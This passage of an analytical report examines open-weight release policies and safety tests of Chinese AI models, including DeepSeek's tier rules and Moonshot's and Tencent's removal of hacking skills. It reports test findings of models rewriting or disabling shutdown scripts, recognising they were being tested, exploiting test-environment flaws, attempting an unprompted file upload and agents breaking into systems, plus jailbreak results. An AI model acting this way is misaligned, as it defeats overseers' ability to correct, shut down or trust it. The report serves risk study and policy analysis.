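| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

V4 Pro 0813's safeguards were better than those of the April preview but still weak against deliberate attack. When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model with guardrails was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models Concordia AI tested, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

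Guardrails also reduced how often the model resisted shutdown in tests. It rewrote shutdown scripts to stay on in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. A month earlier, the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI had found similar behavior in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a later and smaller model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when Fangcun AI explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun AI received no money or special access from DeepSeek, so its similar findings make it less likely that Concordia AI went easy on its client.

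Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, particularly in shutdown tests. The models could therefore behave better or worse in ordinary use than these percentages suggest. Concordia AI also saw V4 Pro 0813 look up answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving problems normally, though it found few cases of full cheating. Such shortcuts would tend to make a model look more capable than it is.

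### A marginal-risk argument after the event

Concordia AI's results can support an argument that DeepSeek's release added little risk. If an open-weight model with stronger dangerous capabilities was available in each of the five areas, an attacker who downloaded V4 Pro 0813 would have had a weaker tool than they could get elsewhere. The comparison with GPT 5.6 Sol supports this argument less, because OpenAI can monitor use of that model and ban users.

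The argument justifies the release only if the stronger open models were already available on 13 August. A model that appeared in October could make V4 Pro 0813 less important in November, but it could not have reduced what the release added in August. The argument also depends on attackers caring mostly about capability, and some might prefer a slightly weaker model that is cheaper to run or easier to jailbreak.

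The ranking would have to hold after fine-tuning, too. Wallace and colleagues had fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals. Concordia AI treated the models more evenly, but its black-box tests could not show how much each would gain from fine-tuning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best open rival scores 5 points higher than V4 Pro 0813 on some dangerous task. If fine-tuning adds 12 points to V4 Pro 0813 and 6 to the rival, V4 Pro 0813 ends up 1 point ahead. There is no particular reason to expect DeepSeek's model to gain more than the others, so the original ranking is still some evidence of the ranking after fine-tuning, though weaker evidence when the gap is small.

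The assessment cannot support a worst-case argument like OpenAI's, because Concordia AI tested only what people could get from the model through an API. OpenAI also cited laboratory troubleshooting as the skill in which even its tuned model remained clearly below the experts. But Concordia AI thought V4 Pro 0813 might already make troubleshooting easier for people without the relevant knowledge, so anyone trying to show that a tuned version stayed below OpenAI's High threshold would probably start with a smaller margin.

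V4 Pro 0813 could also trail other models and still exceed a fixed level of danger, because the models ahead of it may be dangerous themselves. Concordia AI similarly warned that weaker dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use, especially for open-weight models without external guardrails.

As far as the coverage shows, DeepSeek has not publicly used the assessment to defend the release. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment. By then the weights had been public for more than three months, so a bad result would have come too late to stop the release. Any rule that makes publication depend on a model's risk, including DeepSeek's own tier policy, needs results like these before the weights are released.

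## DeepSeek's written rules for publishing weights

On the evening of 3 December 2026, eight days after Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro 0813, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks from AI. It was the first time the company had said publicly when it would not publish a model's weights. By the next day the file was gone from DeepSeek's website, as 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported, with screenshots of the company's transparency page from both days.

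观察者网, a Chinese news site, gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), published on 5 December, still described the rules as DeepSeek's policy and did not mention that the file was gone. DeepSeek may have been correcting the document, posted it too early or dropped it. It could also be following the rules internally even if they are not on its website. The document's contents are known from news reports and from copies that social media users saved.

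DeepSeek began by restating its commitment to open weights. It listed five benefits: faster academic research, economic innovation, transparency, local control of data, and customisable defences that make people less dependent on any one system. Tse and colleagues give the same five in the same order at the start of the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November, so DeepSeek probably drew on that framework.

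### Separate approvals for hosting and for weights

DeepSeek makes separate decisions about hosting a model on its website and API and about publishing its weights. This is sensible because V4 Pro 0813 resisted attacks much better with guardrails, and the downloaded weights do not include them.

DeepSeek assesses four domains of risk:

- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
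- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain, spread or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway individuals who make very consequential decisions.
- **Loss of control:** whether people could become unable to steer, change or shut down the model reliably. This includes copying itself, seeking power, resisting changes to its goals and building or improving AI systems on its own.

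According to the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), the evaluators assess in each domain what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the mitigations available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

刘 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek asks about inclination because a model that can deceive people but is not disposed to do so differs from one that is. Once the weights are public, the lack of such a disposition offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can train the model to cooperate. It matters more for loss of control, because most people who run a model do not want it to resist shutdown and so have no reason to train it to. They could still weaken its good behaviour by accident when they fine-tune it for something else.

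DeepSeek also tests models without guardrails before publishing their weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest account of the policy, lists this test among the conditions for the middle of the three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and most other reports describe it as applying to every model that DeepSeek considers publishing. Testing every model would be the better rule, since anyone who downloads a model gets it without guardrails, whatever its tier.

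None of the reports mentions a requirement to test the model by fine-tuning it as an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. DeepSeek had warned in Nature that people could weaken R1's protections by fine-tuning it, so leaving out such a requirement would be a serious omission.

### The ethics committee and the model card

DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to oversee the policy. Its seven or more members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to release weights in the two higher tiers. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of the teams that manage releases.

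This separation should make it harder for someone working toward a launch date to influence a test result. But the committee that uses the result includes product team members, and outside experts take part only when DeepSeek invites them. OpenAI also relied on an internal group for gpt-oss, but METR could publish its own account.

DeepSeek also promised to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. Besides technical details, the card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risks evaluated, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and give the reasons for the release decision. DeepSeek published no such account with R1. If it keeps this promise, readers will at least know which argument it is making for a release.

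DeepSeek says its licences and terms of use will cover the harms it has identified. This is hard to reconcile with its usual MIT licence, which does not restrict use and which it applied to V4 Pro 0813. The company may intend to change the licence or add separate terms.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each model in a tier by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading hosted models, which represent the frontier. It does this separately for each domain and ignores overall rankings.

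| Tier | Capability in the domain | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It completes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | It carries out a red-line analysis, applies strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, considers a staged release and obtains the committee's approval |
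| L3 | At or above the frontier | It shows through a red-line analysis that a documented safety margin remains, and obtains the committee's approval |

A red-line analysis compares the risk a model still poses after mitigation with an outcome or level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. At L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prefer mitigations that still work after release, which favours changes to the training data or the model itself over filters on a server.

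For any release, DeepSeek records how severe each harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the model adds to the risk and to risk that builds up over time. If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

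Suppose DeepSeek has a new model with the following scores, where a higher score means more dangerous capability. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Domain | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest hosted model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 63 | 81 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 71 | 66 | 78 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 62 | 55 | 60 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 44 | 52 | L1 |

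The new model averages about 58 and the hosted models about 68, so an overall ranking would have put the new model well behind the frontier and hidden the problem with manipulation.

For cyberattacks and loss of control, DeepSeek has to do only the ordinary assessment. For chemical and biological risks, it has to carry out a red-line analysis and meet the other L2 conditions. For manipulation, it also has to document a safety margin. Since it cannot publish the weights for some domains and withhold them for others, it has to meet the requirements for all of them before publishing. If DeepSeek cannot show a safety margin for manipulation, it must keep the weights private, though it may still be able to host the model if the guardrails reduce the risk enough. It could also try to remove the model's skill at manipulation and test it again.

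### Where the policy relies on marginal risk

The argument for publishing an L1 model is almost entirely about marginal risk, because attackers can already download something more capable. DeepSeek could still stop an L1 release if the ordinary assessment found an unacceptable risk, but it does not have to compare the model with a red line. At L2 and L3 it must make that comparison, which adds a test of absolute risk. The existence of a stronger rival is then not enough to justify release, because both models could cross the red line.

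V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been rated L1 in every domain if the stronger open-weight models in Concordia AI's comparison were already out when DeepSeek published it. DeepSeek could then have released the model under these rules without a red-line analysis, even though the model's safety scores fell sharply under jailbreaks. R1 might have faced a stricter review, because in January 2025 it was so far ahead of other open models in reasoning that it could well have reached L2 in some domain.

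The tiers also shift when other companies release models. Suppose another developer releases an open-weight model that scores 74 on chemical and biological risks before DeepSeek publishes the model in the example. DeepSeek's model, at 71, drops from L2 to L1 in that domain, and the red-line analysis is no longer required there. This makes some sense, because attackers could now download the stronger model. But if both models are dangerous, DeepSeek can skip the analysis just when the danger has become more widely available.

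The boundary of L3 is harder to defend on these grounds. If a hosted model reached 65 on manipulation, DeepSeek's model would fall from L3 to L2 and no longer need a documented margin. An advance by OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore loosen the rules for DeepSeek's weights, even though attackers cannot use a hosted model as freely as one they have downloaded.

DeepSeek's own releases may have the same effect. If it publishes an L2 model that becomes the strongest open-weight model in a domain, a slightly weaker successor would be L1. The reports mention no rule that excludes DeepSeek's earlier models from the comparison. Developers also have some reason to let a competitor publish first, since the second model may need less review. However, DeepSeek's L2 test does catch a second model that is equally capable, which Meta's old "uniquely enable" test would have missed.

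### Red lines without published numbers

For its red lines, DeepSeek refers to the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. The framework has five kinds of red line, covering cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek combines biological and chemical risks into one domain, so it has five red lines for four domains.

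The framework describes a risk by where people deploy the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its capabilities would make the harm possible. It also has yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its precautions before a model reaches a red line.

A red line of this kind is an unacceptable outcome, so a developer needs a way to express how far a model is from causing it. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek also did not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. The model card must give reasons for a release, but DeepSeek could meet that requirement with one sentence saying the margin was sufficient.

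DeepSeek says it records uncertainty and its sources in such an analysis, but it doesn't say how much of that uncertainty a safety margin has to cover. This matters because the true risk could exceed a limit even when the best estimate is below it. Suppose DeepSeek allowed a release to create at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of some catastrophe, and its experts estimated the chance at 1 in 5,000. (DeepSeek has published no such figures.) The estimate would be five times below the limit, but if the experts could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true chance could be as high as 1 in 500, twice the limit.

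Even finding the tier takes judgement, because a domain covers many skills and a model may lead in only some of them. OpenAI's four biology tests of gpt-oss show the difficulty. On long written answers, Qwen3 Thinking outscored the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which would make gpt-oss L1. The average over all four tests gives a different answer:

| | Tuned gpt-oss | R1-0528 | Qwen3 Thinking | Kimi K2 | o3 |
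|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the four tests, in per cent | 50.3 | 46.3 | 45.9 | 43.7 | 55.1 |

By this measure, gpt-oss beat every open rival but stayed below o3, so it would be L2 if o3 represented the frontier. The choice of tests would have decided whether a red-line analysis was necessary. A simple average is not obviously right either, since lacking one skill, such as laboratory troubleshooting, might hold an attacker back. DeepSeek could avoid much of this problem by preregistering the tests, the reference models and the way it combines scores. It would also need to say how it would treat models whose scores are too close to tell apart.

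### How the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework differs

The framework by Tse and colleagues is a companion to the one from which DeepSeek took its red lines. It offers advice to developers in general, whereas DeepSeek's policy sets rules for one company. Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, to the three of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Societal resilience means how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. Better cyber defences strengthen it, as do companies that check orders for synthetic DNA.

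They want developers to judge the four dimensions together. The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what the society can absorb, so the same model might be acceptable in one year or country but not in another. This is reasonable in principle but awkward for open weights, because people everywhere can download them. For a threat like a pandemic, a developer would have to consider the places least able to cope as well as its own country.

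Tse and colleagues recommend a lower alarm threshold for open weights than for hosted models because the developer cannot control where people use the model and because more kinds of attackers can modify it. They also want developers to test models by fine-tuning them, so a developer that does both must avoid counting the danger from modification twice. A somewhat lower threshold would still make sense, since even a model that nobody can improve is more dangerous when nobody can monitor it. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be, and they allow that it could rise over time if the open-source community becomes good at finding threats.

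Under DeepSeek's rules, marginal risk mainly determines how closely a model is examined. A release that exceeds the most capable hosted models requires the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them requires standard evaluations, and one well below them can have a lighter review.

The release decision depends on which of three zones the model falls in. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have maliciously modified. This is stricter than DeepSeek's L1, which compares the model with others and, as far as the reports describe it, does not account for later modification. A yellow-zone model calls for a restricted or staged release, and a model that crosses a red line stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again.

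Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The early stages let a developer reconsider the release and give defenders time to prepare. They cannot reveal everything people will do with the weights, because outsiders can modify the model freely only once the weights are published.

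The two documents also treat loss of control differently. Tse and colleagues leave it out of the risks they identify for open weights because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model makes loss of control worse than hosting it does. They say they will revisit this exclusion if the evidence changes. They still adopt the red line for loss of control, so a model that crossed it would stay unpublished.

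Concordia AI's own assessment of V4 Pro 0813, published the same month, provides some contrary evidence. The model resisted shutdown much more often without guardrails, which downloaded copies lack. The tests were artificial and the model had limited ability to act on its own, so the results do not show that its release created a serious danger. But they are a good reason for DeepSeek to include loss of control among its four domains.

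### Developers' worries and reporters' doubts

Many developers worried that DeepSeek was preparing to stop publishing its models, 观察者网 reported. The site disagreed, citing the company's commitment to open weights at the start of the document. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* also stressed that DeepSeek wanted to preserve the value of open source while managing the risks. The rules support this reading for now, because a model that trails the frontier in all four domains cannot be L3, and CAISI had put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. The worry would be more realistic if DeepSeek caught up in even one domain. ChinaTechNews noted that users abroad might then have to choose between DeepSeek's hosted service and older or less capable downloads.

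Other reporters doubted that DeepSeek would follow the rules. 刘 questioned whether companies in such a competitive market would keep voluntary promises when safety conflicted with business. 程 wrote that the real test would be whether DeepSeek continued to test its models without guardrails, how it measured the safety margin, and whether it could respond in time to signs of trouble after a release.

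Commercial pressure could lead DeepSeek to publish a risky model to stay popular with developers, or to keep a safe one private so that customers have to pay for its hosted service. In the second case, it could cite L3 as the reason. Without the margin analysis, outsiders would struggle to tell whether DeepSeek had made either decision on safety grounds.

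## Qwen, capable models released with little stated justification

DeepSeek's policy requires an ordinary safety assessment even for a model that trails the best open-weight models, and the model card must summarise the results. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, has usually published much less. For Qwen2.5 in 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025, it reported scores in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and languages, but no tests of whether the models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It therefore gave outsiders no inability argument or marginal-risk argument that they could check.

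### What developers reported in 2025

Alibaba was not unusual in this. Casper and colleagues ranked organisations by their downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 and took the most popular 2025 model from each of the top ten. They then searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open weights. Two of the five were choosing training data for safety and testing the model after tampering:

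| Model | Developer | Safe choice of training data | Tests after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1 to 3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1 to 3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
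| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten developers mentioned the other three safeguards: training models to resist tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing altered copies. Alibaba wrote as much about Qwen as Google did about Gemma 3, and more than four of the other developers did about their models.

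The survey counted only the precautions that developers described, so it may have missed others. Casper and colleagues also did not judge whether the safeguards worked. For instance, OpenAI's paragraph on training data describes a step that made little difference to gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. Because the survey did not cover tests of biological or hacking ability, a developer could have run many such tests and still have a row of "no mention".

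Casper and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gaps: developers do not use these safeguards, they use them without saying so, or nobody yet has versions that work well. They add that companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards that determined users can eventually remove, because the work is risky and brings limited reward. Practice can change quickly, though. Z.AI mentioned none of the five safeguards in 2025, but a year later it helped write a framework that calls for tampering tests, and it released GLM-5.3 in stages.

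### What a filter model can show

Alibaba has done more on content safety. It released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that check text for harmful content. According to BestHub's *Inside Qwen’s Midnight Release*, Alibaba trained them on 1.19 million labelled examples and published them in three sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They cover 119 languages and dialects and classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe. One version checks an answer while another model is still generating it, so an operator can stop a harmful answer partway through.

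Qwen3Guard is useful to a company that runs a chatbot on Qwen, but it is a separate download, so someone who wants harmful answers can choose not to install it. Casper and colleagues left such tools out of their survey for this reason, though they called them a meaningful contribution to the safety of open models.

A filter's accuracy also doesn't show how dangerous the filtered model is. Suppose two models answer a question about growing a pathogen, one correctly and the other with an error that would ruin the experiment. The filter should mark both answers unsafe, but a dangerous-capability evaluation would have to tell them apart, since only the correct one would help an attacker.

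### What outsiders measured

Much of the public evidence on Qwen's dangerous capabilities comes from studies of other subjects. For example, OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss included an untuned Qwen3 Thinking, which did well on long written answers but poorly on laboratory troubleshooting.

The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues showed that modified Qwen models can be more dangerous than the originals. Alibaba reported no such experiments for Qwen3.

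In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, said that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) described the result as rare and quoted Cohere's Nick Frosst, who said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". This matters to a business that gives the model access to private files, although anyone who runs the weights can also disconnect the model from the internet. It isn't evidence about whether Qwen could help with a weapon.

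### Qwen3 as someone else's baseline

Alibaba published no risk case for Qwen3, and DeepSeek published none with R1. Their releases still helped OpenAI justify releasing gpt-oss, because OpenAI used both models as baselines.

OpenAI could legitimately include Qwen3 when measuring the marginal risk of gpt-oss. Marginal risk depends on what attackers can already download, whether or not the developer had a good reason to release it. If OpenAI had left out Qwen3 because Alibaba had not justified the release, it would have overstated what gpt-oss added. But the earlier release should not be treated as evidence that this level of danger is acceptable. Alibaba had not claimed that it was, and OpenAI needed its own High threshold to argue that.

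Qwen3 also mattered less to OpenAI's conclusion than its place in the comparison might suggest. It was the best open rival on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, the long written answers, where R1-0528 also outscored the tuned gpt-oss. Removing Qwen3 Thinking would not have changed the gaps on the other three. A later developer might depend on Qwen much more, particularly if it were the only open model at its level.

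### The case for saying little

Alibaba's silence has a reasonable defence. A model that trails what people can already download adds little risk, and a thorough safety case takes money and expert time. Alibaba publishes many models, some far too small to interest a weapon-maker, and running an uplift study on each would be wasteful. Outsiders can also test the weights themselves, as OpenAI did.

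This defence is strongest for Qwen2.5. An abstract on Hugging Face describes Qwen2.5-Plus, a hosted model, as competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max private, according to the online primer *Alibaba Qwen 2.5*. In April 2025, OpenAI was still arguing that its own models lacked dangerous capabilities, so Alibaba could plausibly have made the same argument in a few paragraphs for the models it published.

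It is less clear that Qwen3 Thinking was behind. Its average score on OpenAI's four biology tests was less than half a point below that of R1-0528, which was already public. On the long written answers alone, it scored above o3, though perhaps only by chance. If Alibaba had applied DeepSeek's later tiers, using o3 as the frontier model, Qwen3 would have been in L1 based on the average and L3 based on the written answers. Whether Qwen3 was behind therefore depended on which biology tests one chose, and Alibaba had published no biology test results.

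Any developer that defends a release by saying its model trails others has to test the model for dangerous skills to know whether it trails in those too. A model that ranks lower overall can still lead in one domain. Outsiders can run these tests, but their results usually come after the weights are public.

### Qwen3.8-Max

The defence became harder to make in August 2026, when Alibaba first released the weights of a Max model, the most capable in each generation. It had kept earlier Max models on its own servers, including one that *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* placed in the top rank of models built in China. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August and published its weights within a week, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba trained it for long programming and office tasks.

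The downloadable version handles only text, while the hosted version also accepts images. This slightly limits what an attacker could do with the downloadable version, since it cannot interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

*AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presented the release as a step forward in openness and performance, and mentioned no safety evaluation. It did argue that open-weight models in general are cheaper than hosted ones and reduce the risk of leaking data because users can run them locally. It also cited an incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and OpenAI then used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate.

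That example shows that open models can help defenders. It also shows why a developer should test for hacking ability before publishing weights, because an attacker could download a sufficiently capable model and deliberately use it to do what OpenAI's agents did in a test. Xinhua's argument is about benefits, which readers can't weigh against a risk that nobody has estimated.

Alibaba could have made a marginal-risk argument. Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, then the largest and best-performing open-weight model, a few weeks earlier. If K3 was at least as good at the dangerous tasks and its weights were already public, Qwen3.8-Max probably added little for an attacker able to run either one. To make this argument properly, Alibaba would have needed to compare the two models on biology and hacking.

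The comparison with K3 would not have covered Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba published at the same time. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, its 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes, so they fit on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.8-Max would need at least 60 such processors in the same format. For someone with a single processor, the relevant baseline is other small models, and a small model could be a real advance even if K3 is far more capable.

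An argument that Qwen3.8-Max trailed the best hosted models would be even weaker support for releasing it. If open models lagged by 6 to 12 months, the best ones in August 2026 would have matched hosted models that already needed extra safeguards. The lag may be longer in biology, so this does not show that Qwen3.8-Max was dangerous. But developers could no longer assume that a model was safe because it was behind the frontier, and a developer making that argument in 2026 needed more evidence than one releasing a model in 2024.

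### Alibaba's statement on cyberattack skills

On 4 December 2026, 观察者网 reported that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to limit the risks of open-weight releases by reducing the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models. It gave no source or date for the announcements. In Alibaba's case, the report appears to refer to the launch of Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that at that launch Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws, and added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026) also reported the removal of the attack data.

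Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, so the link to open weights is weaker than 观察者网 suggested. There is little reason to think Alibaba withheld the weights for safety. It had kept those of every earlier Max model private except Qwen3.8-Max, and a company that sells access to its best model has an obvious commercial motive to withhold its weights.

Qwen4-Max was also strong enough that a published version would have needed a proper risk case. The Korean summary *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12. In Stan's two programming examples, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 against 74.2 for Opus 5.5 on one test and 48.5 against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 on the other. A developer could cite the second result, but not the first,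 to argue that the model was well behind.

The measures will matter more for the next open releases. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* that Alibaba plans to publish smaller models based on the same technologies. If Alibaba also leaves attack data out of the training of these models, some of the effect could survive in downloaded copies, though finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The extra safety training is likely to be less durable if it mainly teaches the models to refuse.

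Alibaba could support a claim about the smaller models without an elaborate safety case. It could compare each one with the strongest open model of similar size on a few biology and hacking tests, then repeat the tests after fine-tuning the model to carry out attacks.

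## Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, removing dangerous skills before release

Alibaba said in November 2026 that it had left attack data out of Qwen4-Max, but it kept that model's weights private. Two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Tencent, made similar cuts to models they meant people to download, Kimi K3.1 Pro (announced on 23 October) and Hy4 (announced on 4 November). Both described the cuts as part of a responsible release.

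A developer that has removed a dangerous skill can argue that its model cannot help with an attack because it never learned how. This is a form of inability argument, and unlike the claim that a model adds little risk, it does not depend on a comparison with other models. It also suits open weights better than most safeguards do, because fine-tuning can undo a refusal, but an attacker has to supply any knowledge that the model never acquired. The argument works if the removal brought the skill down to a harmless level and if restoring it would take an attacker more resources than getting the same help elsewhere.

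### What Moonshot took out

K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July. The company's Kimi blog describes it as K3 with far more post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into one that carries out tasks. As Moonshot increased this training, it found that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the company's response. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

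Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.

To measure the effect, Moonshot used an internal test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the scores for two other models as well:

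| Model | Tasks solved, in per cent | Equivalent number out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5 | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the four percentages, which all match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. The test therefore probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, the published model completed two fewer tasks than the uncut one. That difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 60% to 92% for the published model and from 71% to 97% for the uncut one. The ten-task improvement over K3 is much too large to be explained by chance.

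Taking the scores at face value, K3.1 Pro gained 48 points over K3 with the cuts and would have gained 57 without them, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the new hacking ability. Points can understate a change near the top of a scale, and the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the uncut model's score was for three attempts at each task, and an attacker who has the weights can make more. If attempts were independent and all the tasks equally hard, the published model would match that score with four or five attempts.

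Maier rightly calls this with-and-without comparison rare and valuable. Few developers have published results showing how little a safeguard did. He also points out that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download.

### What "absolute frontier" means

Moonshot's aim is a limit on marginal risk, despite the word "absolute", because the frontier moves when other models improve. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Those models are mostly hosted, so they are a weak baseline for published weights.

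The cuts may have mattered more for the model's rank among open-weight models. On Moonshot's test, the uncut version scored above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the published version scored below it. With 21 tasks in the test, each gap would have been one task. If V4.1 Flash was the strongest open-weight model at hacking, the cuts would have moved K3.1 Pro from L2 to L1 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's later policy, and it would not have needed a red-line analysis.

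British and American government testers had examined K3 before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes K3 as substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before, although the model's vulnerability research did not lead to a confirmed security impact. Moonshot cannot rely on either assessment for K3.1 Pro, which solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's own test.

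### Tencent's defensive filter

Tencent said it filtered its training data to remove material on developing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). The remaining cybersecurity content was "defensive" and, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), included finding software flaws and helping to fix them.

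Tencent's security staff tested Hy4 and found no sign of a higher risk that people would use it to break into software. They also found that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. Reports of the launch gave these conclusions but included no scores or comparison between Hy4 and a version trained on the full data. Tencent said it would publish the weights and system cards (documents on how a model was tested and what risks it poses) "in the coming days".

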